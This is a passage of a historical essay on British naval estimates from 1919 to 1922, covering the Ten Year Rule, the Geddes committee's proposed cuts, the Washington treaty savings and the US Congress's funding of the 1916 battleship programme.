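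Many accounts instead name Winston Churchill as the rule's instigator. As Secretary of State for War and Air in 1919, he ran two of the departments that the Treasury most wanted to cut, and Gamble does not list him among the ministers at the meeting of 11 August. Bell (2010) concludes in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule* that Churchill was not the instigator. His later involvement helps explain how the story arose. The catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre lists a memorandum on the decision that he drafted in 1920 for the Committee of Imperial Defence, the cabinet's forum for strategy. As Chancellor in 1928, he persuaded the cabinet to make the rule renew itself. When he denounced the weakness of Britain's defences in the 1930s, his critics had a reason to trace that weakness back to him.

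The Ten Year Rule predates the Geddes committee, which some popular pages credit with creating it. The committee was formed in August 1921 and quoted the rule in the second paragraph of its report. Many people may well have first read it there, because the Finance Committee had decided in 1919 not to announce it in Parliament.

### How much the navy cut

British naval estimates fell by about half between July 1919 and March 1921. Most of the fall came in a single year.

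| Financial year | Naval estimates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–19 | No ordinary estimate | War spending on an unlimited vote of credit |
| 1919–20 | £149.2 million in March, £171 million in July, £158 million by December | Demobilisation, higher pay and unpaid war bills |
| 1920–21 | £84.5 million, later raised to about £90 million | Most war costs ended and the navy shrank below its 1914 size |
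| 1921–22 | £82.5 million | Small cuts, falling prices and the first £2.5 million for replacement ships |

These figures are net of the Admiralty's own receipts, such as those from selling surplus ships. Actual spending could differ from the estimates. According to Hansard, the Admiralty asked Parliament in March 1922 to cover £1,632,990 that it had spent beyond its grants in 1920–21. Adding this to the revised estimate gives total spending of about £92 million for the year.

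On the Admiralty's figures, nearly three-quarters of the fall in 1920–21 came from the end of the war and would have happened with or without a planning rule. In July 1919 Long counted £75 million of war costs. By October, according to Gamble, the Board expected about £12 million of war costs to remain in 1920–21. That is a fall of some £63 million, out of a total fall of £86.5 million between the July request and the first estimate for 1920–21. The division is rough, because the Admiralty supplied both figures for war costs and liked to show that its peacetime navy was cheap.

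The rest of the fall included real reductions. Long told the Commons in March 1920, according to Hansard, that the navy had 407,317 men at the Armistice and more than 257,000 a year later. It would have at most 136,000 in 1920–21 and was heading for 127,500. Both figures were below the 151,000 planned before the war, but the navy cost about 64 per cent more, partly because of pay. The Admiralty's *British Navy Estimates* (1919) set aside £26 million in wages for up to 280,000 men, about 60 per cent more per man than the £8.8 million for 151,000 in 1914–15.

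The following year, the gross estimates fell by only about 5 per cent, from £96.5 million to £91.25 million. Prices had begun to fall by then, so the navy may have been able to buy as much as before.

In the spring and summer of 1921, the Admiralty reviewed its spending again, Vote by Vote, for 1922–23. According to Hansard, Leopold Amery later told the Commons that this review had found savings of £15.3 million. He attributed about £6 million to lower wages and prices and the settling of war liabilities, and £9.25 million to the Admiralty's own economies. Amery was defending his department, but if his division is even roughly right, deliberate cuts now made up most of the saving. These cuts came two years after the cabinet adopted the Ten Year Rule, and during a slump.

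### Whether the rule made a difference

Historians long treated the Ten Year Rule as the basis of Treasury control over the services from 1919 to 1932. The naval historian Stephen Roskill, quoted by Gamble, wrote that the Treasury "had only to declare a proposal ran counter" to the rule to kill it. The order of events supports this view. The cabinet adopted the assumption, capped the estimates and stopped construction on the same day, and spending then fell steeply. The Board's decision to do without a building programme for six years shows that the admirals understood what ministers wanted. Later admirals also blamed the rule. In 1931 the First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, told the Committee of Imperial Defence that the ten-year decision and the pressure for economy had left the fleet unable to protect British trade in a war.

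The popular version of the argument relies too much on spending totals. International School History says that the rule justified immediate cuts and that defence spending fell from £692 million in 1919–20 to £115 million in 1921–22. The £115 million figure cannot be right, because the navy asked for £82.5 million that year and the army spent more than that. The £692 million figure is from a year when Britain was still paying off a wartime army and navy.

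Ferris (1987), in *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924*, overturned the older account by tracing how ministers and the services made policy in these years. He found that the Treasury's power to cut the estimates was far from unlimited, and that the rule had little influence on what the services did before 1924. The rule took on its familiar character only between 1924 and 1926. In a later chapter, *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, Ferris (1989) pointed out that Churchill, who did use the rule as Chancellor, reduced the service estimates far less in 1925–29 than his predecessors had in 1921–22 or in 1922–24. The deeper cuts therefore came before the rule had much force and need another explanation. Bell goes further, arguing that historians have exaggerated the rule's effect even in the later 1920s.

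The naval figures for 1919–21 mostly bear Ferris out. In October 1919, two months after the cabinet had set a limit of £60 million, the Admiralty Board asked for £75 million for the next year. The cabinet approved the eventual estimate of £84.5 million without much trouble. The government had published £135 million as its figure for all three services in a "normal year". Crafts (2012), reconstructing what contemporaries could have expected Britain to spend on defence, notes that the Chancellor repeated this figure in July 1920. By then the budget for 1920–21 already provided £230.4 million. That November Chamberlain complained that he saw no satisfactory evidence that the Admiralty regarded the normal year as a limit.

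The Admiralty could reply that £16 million or £17 million of its £75 million was for war bills and temporary family allowances, and that the underlying figure of £58 million or £59 million met the £60 million target. But nobody in the Admiralty seems to have treated that target as a limit on what it would ask for.

The best evidence for the older view is that Britain laid down no capital ships in these two years. Yet the Admiralty had little need of new ones until 1921, because the Americans had not finished theirs. By Gamble's estimate, Long could still wait about a year when he decided in February 1920 not to ask for any. When the admirals did ask, it was five years sooner than the rule was supposed to allow. Ministers raised many objections over the following months, but in Gamble's account nobody tried to settle the matter by citing the Ten Year Rule.

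### A standard set by another country's shipyards

The rule had so little effect partly because the cabinet soon adopted a policy that worked against it. The War Cabinet's reference to a "pre-war standard" had left the United States out of the comparison. Long told the Board that Lloyd George intended this, and the government said the same in its instructions to Viscount Grey, whom it was sending to Washington. But on 17 March 1920 Long announced the one-power standard to the Commons. According to Hansard, he said that only the American navy came near the British in strength, and that the idea of competing with it was "repugnant to us all".

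A government can expect ten years of peace and still want a navy equal to any other, but the two policies conflicted over cost. The Ten Year Rule tied spending to the likelihood of war, which British ministers could judge for themselves, while the one-power standard tied it to what Congress chose to build. Long's estimates for 1920–21 contained no new capital ships, so the one-power standard cost nothing in its first year.

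Lord Jellicoe, who had commanded the fleet at Jutland, toured the Pacific dominions in 1919 to advise on their defence. He recommended a separate Far Eastern fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, but the cabinet never came close to paying for it. Admiral David Beatty, who became First Sea Lord in November 1919, had the more limited aim of replacing ships that Jutland had made obsolete.

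In January 1920 Beatty told the government that it must either agree with the United States to limit navies or build enough ships to match the American programme. The Board had presented the same choice the previous October. Gamble recounts that in July Beatty set out a timetable for the second option. Ships finished before the war were to last 15 years and post-Jutland ships 20, so four capital ships would have to be started in 1921 and four more in 1922. The Admiralty put the cost of the whole programme, including aircraft carriers, smaller craft and a floating dock, at £84.5 million. That was as much as the entire navy was expected to cost in 1920–21, though the payments would have been spread over several years. In August the cabinet noted that it had not committed itself to anything.

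In November the Board renewed its request, warning that even if building began promptly, Britain would fall below the one-power standard between 1923 and 1925. But the Finance Committee had just learned that government spending was running £250 million above the £850 million planned for a normal year, and that the estimates for the three services had risen from £230.5 million to £255 million. It asked the Treasury to find at least £100 million of cuts in the service estimates. Chamberlain warned that if Britain entered a building competition with the United States, all hope of reducing the navy Votes would disappear indefinitely.

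### The meeting of 14 December 1920

Lloyd George responded by questioning whether the navy needed battleships. Rear-Admiral Sir Percy Scott, a retired gunnery expert, and other critics were arguing in the newspapers that submarines and aircraft had made the capital ship obsolete. On 7 December Lloyd George proposed an inquiry to the Finance Committee, where no one represented the services. The next day the full cabinet agreed to approve no construction until it had established the lessons of the war. As Gamble points out, this postponed the expense and might remove it if smaller craft could do the work.

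The Committee of Imperial Defence took up the question on 14 December. Lloyd George had planned the discussion over dinner two nights before with Hankey and Lord Haldane, a former war minister. They would ask first whom Britain might have to fight, then how, and only then with what ships. Lloyd George told the committee that no European navy was a danger, which left Japan and the United States. Both were friendly, he said, but they were building fleets against each other, and Britain had to consider how they might use them.

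On the prospect of a naval race with the United States, The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes him as saying that Britain "should be up against the greatest resources in the world". He thought a decision to compete would be the biggest the government had taken since 1914, and conceivably bigger than the one it took then. The United States could also demand hard terms for repaying Britain's war debt. He did not think Britain could win if the race ended in war, because it could not defend the Canadian border. He suggested instead dividing the oceans into spheres, with Britain looking after the North Sea, the Mediterranean and the Indian seas.

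Churchill replied that the seas were indivisible and that Britain had to remain the strongest naval power. He wanted to measure strength by guns, armour, crews and ships of every class, rather than by post-Jutland ships alone. Beatty partly agreed. He was willing to have nine post-Jutland ships of over 40,000 tons against the Americans' twelve, relying on better design and a better-balanced fleet to make up the difference. Without a new programme, Britain would have only one such ship, the *Hood*.

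Beatty also warned that Britain was losing the means to build warships. A large armaments works near Manchester had closed, and the armaments firm Vickers had taken an order for 7,600 tons of armour plate from Japan. This was a problem for ministers who hoped to save money by waiting, because if the armour makers went out of business, Britain would not be able to catch up quickly later, however much it spent. When Britain rearmed in the 1930s, it had to buy armour from Czechoslovakia.

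Chamberlain wanted to avoid a naval race. Bonar Law observed that the Americans were having trouble finding crews, and that British shipbuilding would only arouse their pride. He was willing to accept some risk at sea while the government tried diplomacy. Lloyd George agreed, and the committee decided to have the Foreign Secretary ask Sir Auckland Geddes, the ambassador in Washington, about the prospects for limiting armaments.

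Money was at the centre of this discussion, but ministers also considered whether Britain could win a naval race. Britain had run an expensive one before 1914 against Germany, a weaker country than the United States. Lloyd George expected a race with the Americans to cost more and Britain to lose it. Yet he was as unwilling as Beatty to accept second place in public. On 23 December he confirmed the one-power standard but refused to discuss laying down the ships that Beatty said it required.

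### An inquiry with two reports

The inquiry that followed had six members. Bonar Law, the chairman, had doubts about spending, as did Sir Robert Horne, the President of the Board of Trade, and Sir Eric Geddes, the Minister of Transport. Beatty, Churchill and Long supported the capital ship, but Long was too ill to attend most of the meetings. Hankey wrote in his diary that Lloyd George "wants to be able to prove that the Capital Ship is doomed".

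The fourteen witnesses did not give him his proof. According to Gamble's summary of their evidence, Sir Hugh Trenchard, the head of the air force, claimed only that capital ships would lose importance if Britain concentrated on developing aircraft. Rear-Admiral Herbert Richmond, the president of the naval college at Greenwich, agreed with Beatty that the capital ship was still the basis of sea power. But he opposed the building programme, arguing that capital ships would be useless if Britain could not also afford the cruisers, flotillas and bases they needed.

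Bonar Law approached the financial question differently, asking Rear-Admiral Roger Keyes whether any number of battleships could keep the trade route to Canada open in a war with the United States. Keyes admitted that the navy could not keep it open all the time, though it might get a large convoy through. Bonar Law concluded that Britain would lose the war and, for a time, Canada. If he was right, battleships built to match the American fleet would not protect what Britain most needed to protect in such a war.

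The committee finished in March 1921 with two reports, printed on facing pages. In the first, Bonar Law, Horne and Geddes found no adequate evidence that the capital ship was obsolete, but doubted that it was wise to build "big and costly vessels at the present time". In the second, Beatty, with the agreement of Churchill and Long, called for new ships without delay. Gamble takes the inquiry as evidence that the cabinet had lost faith in the battleship, and he gives this more weight than earlier historians did in explaining why Britain accepted limits. The first report supports him only in part, because its signatories had doubts about the capital ship but advised the government to put off paying for it.

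### Four ships in 1921

By then Lloyd George had appointed Lord Lee as First Lord of the Admiralty. The press was campaigning against government waste, and Lloyd George had first offered the post to Lord Rothermere, a newspaper owner who had written of "the folly of the big battleship". Rothermere refused. According to The National Interest, Lloyd George ordered Lee to cut spending and, if necessary, tell the admirals to go to hell.

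Within weeks Lee asked Parliament for the first money for new capital ships. Navy General Board dates the decision to the first half of March 1921, when Lloyd George gave the Admiralty funds to start four of its eight ships, on condition that the dominions contributed. In his memorandum, which The Spectator summarised, Lee softened the one-power standard by saying it did not require equal numbers. He also took up Beatty's argument about the armour makers, warning of "an irrevocable loss of time and building facilities".

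The dominions did not meet the condition. At the Imperial Conference that summer, their leaders reaffirmed the one-power standard as a minimum, but Gamble finds that the meeting ended any prospect that they would help pay for a building programme. The government presented its proposal for the four ships to the Commons in August anyway, and the Admiralty ordered them in October, while the Ten Year Rule was still in force.

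It is hard to explain Britain's plan to build replacement ships on financial grounds, except that the first instalment was small. Ministers had promised the country a navy second to none, and they would break that promise within three years unless they built new ships or the Americans stopped building. They preferred an agreement but could not be sure of getting one. Amery told Parliament in March 1922 (Hansard) that, before the Washington Conference, the Admiralty had hoped the talks might prevent further American and Japanese programmes, and perhaps stop some ships that those countries had barely begun. Nobody at the Admiralty had been "sanguine enough to imagine" that the talks could affect Britain's first four replacement ships, or even the first eight.

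At the end of July 1921, the Admiralty sent the Treasury its plans for 1922–23, asking for £81.2 million, only £1.3 million less than the year before. The new ships would use up more than three-quarters of the £15.3 million of savings that Amery described in their first full year of construction, and the Admiralty expected £3.5 million less from selling surplus vessels and munitions.

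## The Geddes committee and the Royal Navy

A few days after the Admiralty sent the Treasury its plans for 1922–23, the cabinet agreed to let a committee of businessmen look for cuts in every large department. Sir Eric Geddes, a former railway manager who had been First Lord of the Admiralty during the war, chaired the committee. It found fault with the navy's crews, dockyards and stores, but did not review the four new battle cruisers, which the Five-Power Treaty stopped.

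### The campaign against waste

In January 1921 Lord Rothermere used one of his newspapers, the *Sunday Pictorial*, to announce the founding of an Anti-Waste League. The League ran by-election candidates who called for lower public spending and income tax. Rothermere and his brother, Lord Northcliffe, could promote the campaign to a large audience. McDonald (1989), in *The Geddes Committee and the Formulation of Public Expenditure Policy, 1921–1922*, estimates that their *Daily Mirror*, *Daily Mail* and *Times* had nearly half the circulation of London's morning papers.

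The League won three by-elections in the first half of 1921, at Dover, Hertford and St George's, Westminster. The coalition had started the parliament with 478 of the 707 seats, so these defeats did not threaten its majority. But although it had not held Hertford, the other two seats had belonged to Conservative supporters of the coalition, and Lloyd George depended on Conservative votes. In June, apparently fearing a Conservative revolt, he effectively abandoned Christopher Addison, the minister most closely associated with the government's expensive social programme. Murray Sueter, who won Hertford, attacked the battle cruisers in the debate of August 1921.

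Rothermere's son, Esmond Harmsworth, was also in the Commons. On 13 June, according to Hansard (1921), he asked what the government would do about the demand for economy that voters had expressed at St George's. He complained that a recent Treasury circular would delay savings until the following year. Chamberlain replied that the Treasury had also asked in the circular for savings in the current year.

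### A target of £175 million

The circular of 13 May 1921 dealt with ordinary supply services, the departmental spending that Parliament voted each year, which excluded interest on the debt. Sir Robert Horne, who had succeeded Chamberlain as Chancellor that spring, later asked for much larger cuts than those in the circular. The Committee on National Expenditure set out the figures at the start of its interim report.

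| Ordinary supply services | £ million |
|---|---|
| Cost in 1921–22 | 603 |
| Treasury's target for 1922–23 in May 1921 | 490 |
| Horne's later target, a cut of 175 | 428 |
| Departments' own plans, a cut of 75 | 528 |
| Left for the committee to find | 100 |

Horne had reason to be more demanding, because some of the government's income was about to disappear. According to McDonald, more than a third of its receipts in 1920–21 came from excess profits duty, a wartime tax on business, and special sources, chiefly sales of war assets. A Treasury forecast from about August 1921 implied cuts of £154 million if the government counted the last receipts from the duty as ordinary revenue, and £194 million if it did not. Horne's £175 million is almost exactly halfway between the two. But Hansard (1922) records that he later told the Commons that the committee's £100 million was a round figure, well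 above what he expected to save.

The committee judged that many of the reductions departments offered owed little to economy and came mostly from falling prices and wages, windfalls and the end of war costs. The circular had told departments to assume that the cost of living would be double its pre-war level. In 1922–23 it averaged just under 80 per cent above that level, so falling prices would provide further savings without any effort by the departments.

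Hansard records Asquith as saying that the government turned to outsiders because the departments' replies were so disappointing. The dates make this doubtful, because the Treasury had not asked for the replies until the end of July and the cabinet approved the committee on 2 August. The National Archives' *Geddes axe* dates the formal appointment to 15 August. Some ministers disliked the use of outsiders, but Lloyd George was behind the appointment and probably wanted to show voters that he was acting.

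The committee had five members, all from railways or shipping. The government asked them to recommend "all possible reductions" in supply spending, to take effect at once, paying particular attention to the state of the revenue. The cabinet kept policy decisions for itself, but the committee could point out what policy changes would save. The press was unimpressed at first. Horne recalled critics saying that the government had chosen a "notorious prodigal" as chairman to cover up its own extravagance. Even the Rothermere and Northcliffe papers were lukewarm, which McDonald takes as a sign that their owners wanted more than economy.

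### What the committee left out

The interim report, printed secretly for the cabinet in December 1921, began with the armed services. The Admiralty's provisional estimate for 1922–23 was £81,183,800, compared with £51,550,000 in 1914–15. The committee excluded the £11.8 million for the four battle cruisers, whose contracts the government had suspended, and made "no comments on this expenditure". It examined only the remaining £70 million or so and took no account of any savings that might come from the Washington naval conference.

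Geddes and Horne had both signed the March 1921 report that doubted the wisdom of building such expensive ships, so the committee's silence did not mean approval. The committee was waiting for the conference, and it offered to work out the further savings if the powers agreed to something like the American plan.

The committee cannot have caused the conference. DesRosiers (1966), in *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930*, dates President Harding's invitations to 8 July 1921, more than three weeks before the cabinet approved the committee. Hughes made his offer in November, and the three powers announced their agreement on capital ships on 15 December, the month the cabinet's printers produced the interim report. The demand for spending cuts that led to the committee may well have made British ministers more willing to accept Hughes's terms, but the committee's findings came too late to influence their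 decision.

### Using the Ten Year Rule against the Admiralty

The committee relied heavily on the Ten Year Rule, which ministers had not used to block the new ships in the winter of 1920–21. The committee complained that the Admiralty's plans took "too little account of the period of peace" that the government had told the Admiralty to expect.

The Admiralty wanted to be able to send 30 capital ships to war. The committee counted 20 dreadnought-type capital ships in the United States Navy and 10 in Japan's. The Admiralty planned to keep full peacetime crews in 13 of Britain's 22 battleships, with the other nine in reserve with reduced crews. It also planned to keep full crews in 33 of its 45 light cruisers and 64 of its 177 destroyers. Since newer designs would outclass the older ships, the committee saw little reason to keep so many of them ready for a war that the government did not expect.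 It suggested moving some capital ships into reserve, selling some of those already there, and reducing the smaller craft in proportion. Putting one light cruiser into reserve would save £100,000 a year.

In March 1922 Leopold Amery told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the Admiralty had framed its estimates on the ten-year assumption. Both the Admiralty and the Geddes committee could claim to be following the instruction that set this assumption, which also provided for expansion in an emergency. The committee took the expectation of peace as a reason to cut crews, stocks and research. DesRosiers argues that the provision for expansion required the navy to keep a highly trained core of officers and men, which justified its spending on education and science.

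### The 35,000 surplus men

The committee's largest proposal concerned manpower. The Admiralty had asked for 121,600 officers and men, about 21,000 fewer than in 1913–14, but their pay would cost more than twice as much. The committee compared how the Admiralty would use its men in a war with how it would have used them in 1914.

| War allocation of men | 1914 | 1921–22 | Committee's figure for 1922–23 |
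|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting ships | 109,500 | 71,170 | 68,600 |
| Auxiliary vessels, harbour ships and shore posts | 22,700 | 33,580 | 14,300 |
| Coastguard | 2,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| Cadets and boys in training | 8,800 | 5,800 | 4,000 |
| Others | 7,300 | 9,050 | 0 |
| Total | 150,300 | 122,700 | 88,400 |

The committee accepted the Admiralty's own 1922–23 figure for men in the fighting ships, which was 37 per cent lower than in 1914. It then applied the same percentage cut to the 1914 figure for auxiliaries and shore posts. Smaller allowances for the coastguard and trainees brought the total to 88,400. The committee subtracted another 1,800 because it wanted to abolish the separate class of officers' servants. This left 86,600 men, 35,000 fewer than the Admiralty wanted.

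The committee also objected to spending on dockyards, ammunition and officers' attendants. The royal dockyards employed 59,341 men, about 9,000 more than before the war, although the navy had 194 fewer fighting ships. The dockyards paid £3 in wages for every £1 of materials they used, twice the ratio in private yards doing naval work. The navy had fired only a sixth of its authorised ammunition during the war, yet the Admiralty proposed to spend nearly £2 million on more ammunition in a single year. At the home commands, about 20 officers cost £17,000 a year, and their attendants cost slightly more.

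Treasury officials had also written a special report on naval spending. McDonald finds it more aggressive than a memorandum by the official directly responsible for the armed forces. He suspects the tougher line came from a superior named Barstow, who had long opposed naval spending, or from Barstow's deputy.

The committee recommended cutting the naval estimate by £21 million, to £60 million. The War Cabinet had set the same limit in August 1919, but the Admiralty had never kept to it. The £60 million still included the money for the battle cruisers. If the conference stopped them, the committee's proposals would reduce the navy's cost to about £48 million, less in cash than in 1914–15, although pay and prices had risen steeply since then.

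### The Admiralty's reply

The manpower proposal leaked before the government published the report. On 3 January 1922, according to the Horowhenua Chronicle's *British Naval Personnel* (1922), the *Daily Telegraph* revealed the figure of 35,000 and warned that the reduction would expose British trade to grave risks. The Churchill Archives Centre's catalogue also lists a letter from Churchill to Geddes about a press campaign and leaks in favour of the report.

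The government published the committee's first two reports on 10 February, and the Admiralty released a hostile memorandum to the newspapers the same evening. According to *Economy in the Navy*, an article in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, Amery was in charge because Lord Lee was in the United States. Admiral Beatty advised Amery not to ask the cabinet for permission to publish, because it would probably delay or refuse. The memorandum was already in print, and Amery pressed the printers to have it out in time.

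The *Daily Mail* accused the Admiralty of dictating to the civil power, but the row soon died down. The cabinet had given ministers general permission to answer criticisms of their departments, and Chamberlain had the memorandum circulated as a parliamentary paper. According to Hansard, he told the Commons on 16 February that the memorandum did not represent the government's decision.

The Admiralty argued that the committee had accounted for only £14 million of the £21 million in cuts it proposed, and that the rest came from a "general desire to obtain a striking result". Apart from pensions and similar fixed charges, the parts of the estimates that the committee had not examined closely came to about £11 million. Taking the remaining £7 million from these would cut them by more than 60 per cent.

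Amery answered the manpower calculation in the Commons on 16 March. In 1914, according to Hansard, the navy had a reserve fleet as large as its active one. On mobilisation it emptied its schools to man the reserve ships, so most of its men appeared in the war allocation as crews of fighting ships. After the war it scrapped most of the reserve fleet but still needed the schools. For every thousand men at sea, it needed about 600 more who were training, teaching, sick, on leave or travelling to and from foreign stations.

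Amery pointed out that the Admiralty could have eliminated the supposed surplus of men by keeping twenty more old ships at their moorings. By the same method, the Japanese navy, which had no reserve fleet, would have 33,000 unnecessary men out of 82,000.

Geddes wrote to Horne that his committee could not find the errors the Admiralty alleged. On 1 March, according to Hansard, Horne said that the arithmetic was correct but the conclusion did not follow, because the war had shown how useful small craft were. These objections are enough to reject the claim of 35,000 surplus men. The complaints about the shore establishments are stronger, because their peacetime staffs had grown by 23 per cent since 1914 while the navy shrank, and the need to train men does not by itself explain the increase. The Admiralty adopted several of the committee's smaller suggestions. It abolished two commands, gave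 up some yachts and a hospital ship, and replaced the Metropolitan Police in its dockyards with cheaper guards.

### The cabinet's decision

Churchill, now Colonial Secretary, chaired the cabinet committee that reviewed the proposals for the armed services. It began work in January and reported on 4 February. He had supported Beatty's request for new ships a year earlier, but he also suggested naval reductions. His papers at the Churchill Archives Centre include a list of these, with the Admiralty's replies. According to DesRosiers, Beatty told his wife in late February that he expected the Admiralty to win if Churchill and Lord Birkenhead, the Lord Chancellor, continued to support it.

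The Admiralty won on the largest question, the number of men. The cabinet accepted a navy of 98,000 rather than the committee's 86,600, though the Admiralty had still agreed to give up about 20,000. According to Hansard, Parliament voted for 118,500 in 1922–23 because the Admiralty could not discharge so many men at once. The Spectator reported that more than 10,000 dockyard workers would also lose their jobs. The committee had also wanted to close Pembroke dockyard in Wales. In May, according to Hansard, Chamberlain described meeting a deputation from the town, which had grown up around the yard and feared ruin. An admiral in the Commons complained that the government had not acted.

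Other departments also escaped some of the committee's cuts. The committee had recommended savings of £86 million across the government. Horne announced £64 million, according to Hansard, but £11 million of that came from the Washington Conference and from buying less oil for the navy, neither of which the committee had counted. McDonald puts the cut to education at £6.5 million, against the £18 million the committee had proposed.

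### Which savings came from the treaty

The final naval estimate for 1922–23 was £64.9 million, £16.3 million below the Admiralty's provisional figure. The table combines Amery's account of the savings with figures Chamberlain gave in May, reported in Hansard.

| Change from the provisional estimate | £ million | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the four battle cruisers, less the first payments on two smaller battleships | −11.1 | Treaty |
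| Losing the crews of 12 more old capital ships | −0.25 | Treaty |
| Further cuts in crews, ships in commission, fuel, ammunition and dockyard work | −3.9 | Disputed |
| Administrative savings similar to the committee's proposals | −3.0 | Committee |
| Further falls in prices and wages | −1.6 | Neither |
| Pensions and payments to discharged men | +3.1 | Cost of the cuts |
| Net change | −16.3 | |

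The items add up to slightly more than the net change because several are approximate. The savings before the cost of pensions and discharges came to £19.4 million. The treaty directly accounted for nearly three-fifths of that, or almost four-fifths counting the disputed £3.9 million.

Amery credited the £3.9 million saving to the Washington agreements, arguing that they had improved relations so much that the Admiralty did not need to be as ready for immediate war. This plausibly explains putting more destroyers into reserve. But £800,000 of the saving came from cutting or delaying work on ammunition and mines, and the committee had already advised the Admiralty in December to take longer to complete its stock of shells. Amery also had a motive for crediting the treaty, since crediting the committee would have meant admitting that the Admiralty had been wasteful.

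Chamberlain advised the Commons not to separate the two causes too sharply, because the cabinet had considered both when it settled the estimates. McDonald suggests that cancelling the ships may have helped the Admiralty accept cuts the committee wanted.

The saving on the battle cruisers looks much smaller when compared with the previous year's estimates. The Admiralty had only just begun to pay for the ships, so its estimates for new capital ships fell by only about £1.25 million between 1921–22 and 1922–23. The other £10 million or so of the saving was an increase in spending that the Admiralty avoided. In its first year, the treaty mainly stopped the Admiralty from spending the savings it had already found by July 1921 on new ships.

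Ministers took these savings before the treaty was in force. Lord Lee warned that the savings were justified only if all the powers ratified the treaty promptly, and Amery said that the government would have to reconsider if it failed. The treaty came into force more than four months after the financial year ended.

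## Congress and the American programme of 1916

Britain had planned its four battle cruisers in response to ships that the United States Congress ordered in 1916. By 1921 many members of Congress doubted that the American ships were worth their cost, or at least wanted Britain and Japan to stop building too. The American government was under less financial pressure than the British Treasury. It ran a surplus every year from 1920 to 1923, and Congress kept funding the ships until the powers agreed to scrap most of them.

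### Permission to build and money to build

Congress authorised a new warship by passing a law that allowed the navy to build it and limited its cost. The authorisation stood until Congress repealed it, but Congress had to appropriate money for the work in the naval spending bill for each year of construction. Voters elected a new House of Representatives every two years, so the members who voted the money for a ship were not always the ones who had authorised it.

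Opponents of a project could therefore stop it by refusing the money, without repealing the law that authorised it. According to the Congressional Record (1921), Congress provided for a marine biological station at Key West in 1914, on condition that local people gave the land. They gave it and spent $20,000 on the site. Congress appropriated $25,000 in 1916, and "there the thing stopped". In February 1921 Senator Duncan Fletcher of Florida asked for $110,000 to finish the station, and the Senate refused. In the same debate a senator complained, about another project, that the Appropriations Committee was "in effect repealing" a law by refusing the money to carry it out.

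Congress funded new warships under a heading of the naval bill called "increase of the Navy". It could slow the 1916 programme by granting less under this heading than the shipyards could use, or halt it by granting nothing. But members had to pass a naval bill every year because it also paid the sailors, which made it a useful place to attach other business. *The "Little Navy" Faction in the House of Representatives* notes that in 1910 the navy's congressional opponents used the bill to call for a presidential commission on disarmament. Senator William Borah used the same method in 1921.

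### Ten battleships and six battle cruisers

The programme had overwhelming support at first. On 21 July 1916 Senator Charles Thomas of Colorado tried to strike out all ten battleships and reduce the battle cruisers from six to four. He lost by 65 votes to 12, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. Later that day the Senate approved the battleships by 61 votes to 15.

The Senate limited the cost of each battleship to $11.5 million, excluding heavy armour and guns, and of each battle cruiser to $15 million. Sixteen ships at those prices would have cost $205 million, not counting the battleships' armour and guns. In Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Thomas Buckley counts 156 vessels in the whole programme, most of them smaller craft.

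The United States entered the war the following spring and needed destroyers, to protect convoys from submarines, far more than it needed battleships. It put off most of the work on the capital ships until after the war, when labour and materials cost much more. Buckley reports that 15 of the 16 were still unfinished by the autumn of 1921, ranging from about 4 to 86 per cent complete. Hughes's figure of $330 million already spent on those 15 was over one and a half times the Senate's original limit for all 16, though it probably included armour and guns, which the limit left out.

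These figures allow only a rough estimate of the cost of finishing the ships. If the $330 million had paid for half the work, the rest would have cost another $330 million, but if it had paid for only a third, the rest would have cost $660 million. Congress appropriated a little over $90 million for new construction in fiscal 1922 (July 1921 to June 1922). At that rate, the lower sum would have taken almost four years to pay and the higher sum more than seven. Leopold Amery warned the Commons that twelve of the largest American ships would be ready by 1925. For that to happen, either much of the cost had to have been met already or Congress had to start paying faster.

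### Wilson's second programme

President Woodrow Wilson wanted to double the programme. In December 1918 he asked Congress for another ten battleships and six battle cruisers, to be started over three years. He was about to negotiate the peace settlement in Paris, and the threat of a much larger American navy gave him leverage over the British government, whose support he wanted for the League of Nations.

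The House approved the new ships in February 1919, but the Senate had not passed the bill when that Congress ended in March. In April Wilson's representatives told the British that the United States would not pursue the second programme, and Britain agreed not to oppose an amendment to the League's covenant that protected the Monroe Doctrine, the American claim to keep European powers out of the Americas. Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, withdrew the request in May.

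The bargain did not affect the ships of the 1916 programme. Wilson then failed to persuade the Senate to approve American membership of the League, which removed one argument for limiting the programme. Daniels had been willing to give up new ships because the League was supposed to make them unnecessary. With the United States outside the League, he argued that the country needed the largest navy in the world.

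### Borah's resolution

Borah, an Idaho Republican, was one of the League's fiercest opponents. On 14 December 1920 he introduced a resolution asking the president to negotiate with Britain and Japan to halve all three countries' naval building programmes over the next five years. According to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Idaho Senator Urges Cut In*, the resolution would also have declared that the United States would make the cut if the others agreed. It named only Britain and Japan because no other country had a navy strong enough to concern the Americans.

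Borah wanted talks for reasons besides the cost of ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the naval treaties, he feared that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge would lead Warren Harding, the incoming president, into a heavily armed separate peace with Germany and some involvement with the League. Borah hoped to prevent this by cutting the naval budget and sending the president to a conference with a narrower purpose. His resolution also gave opponents of the League a peace proposal of their own.

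Daniels asked the House Naval Affairs Committee for about $600 million for the coming year. The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920) reported that he called a five-year pause in building a "blunder worse than a crime". Two weeks later, according to Century Ireland's *America increases naval expenditure while calling for worldwide disarmament*, he urged Harding to hold an international conference on reducing armaments. Daniels seems to have wanted American yards to keep building during the talks, which would put pressure on the other powers to agree.

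On 20 January 1921 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a revised version of Borah's resolution. The Evening Post's *Reduction of Programmes* (1921) reported that it called for a prompt treaty to reduce the three programmes over five years. The version that became law left the size of the reduction to the negotiators.

### The bill that Congress failed to pass

The first naval bill for fiscal 1922 provided far less than Daniels had requested but kept the shipyards at work. A cable in the Waikato Times' *America's Navy* (1921) reported that the House Naval Committee was offering $90 million for construction, $248 million less than the Navy Department had asked for. The $248 million was probably the cut to the whole bill, because adding it to the bill's total of around $400 million gives a request close to the one The Harvard Crimson reported. If the cut applied to construction alone,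 the department would have wanted $338 million for construction in a single year.

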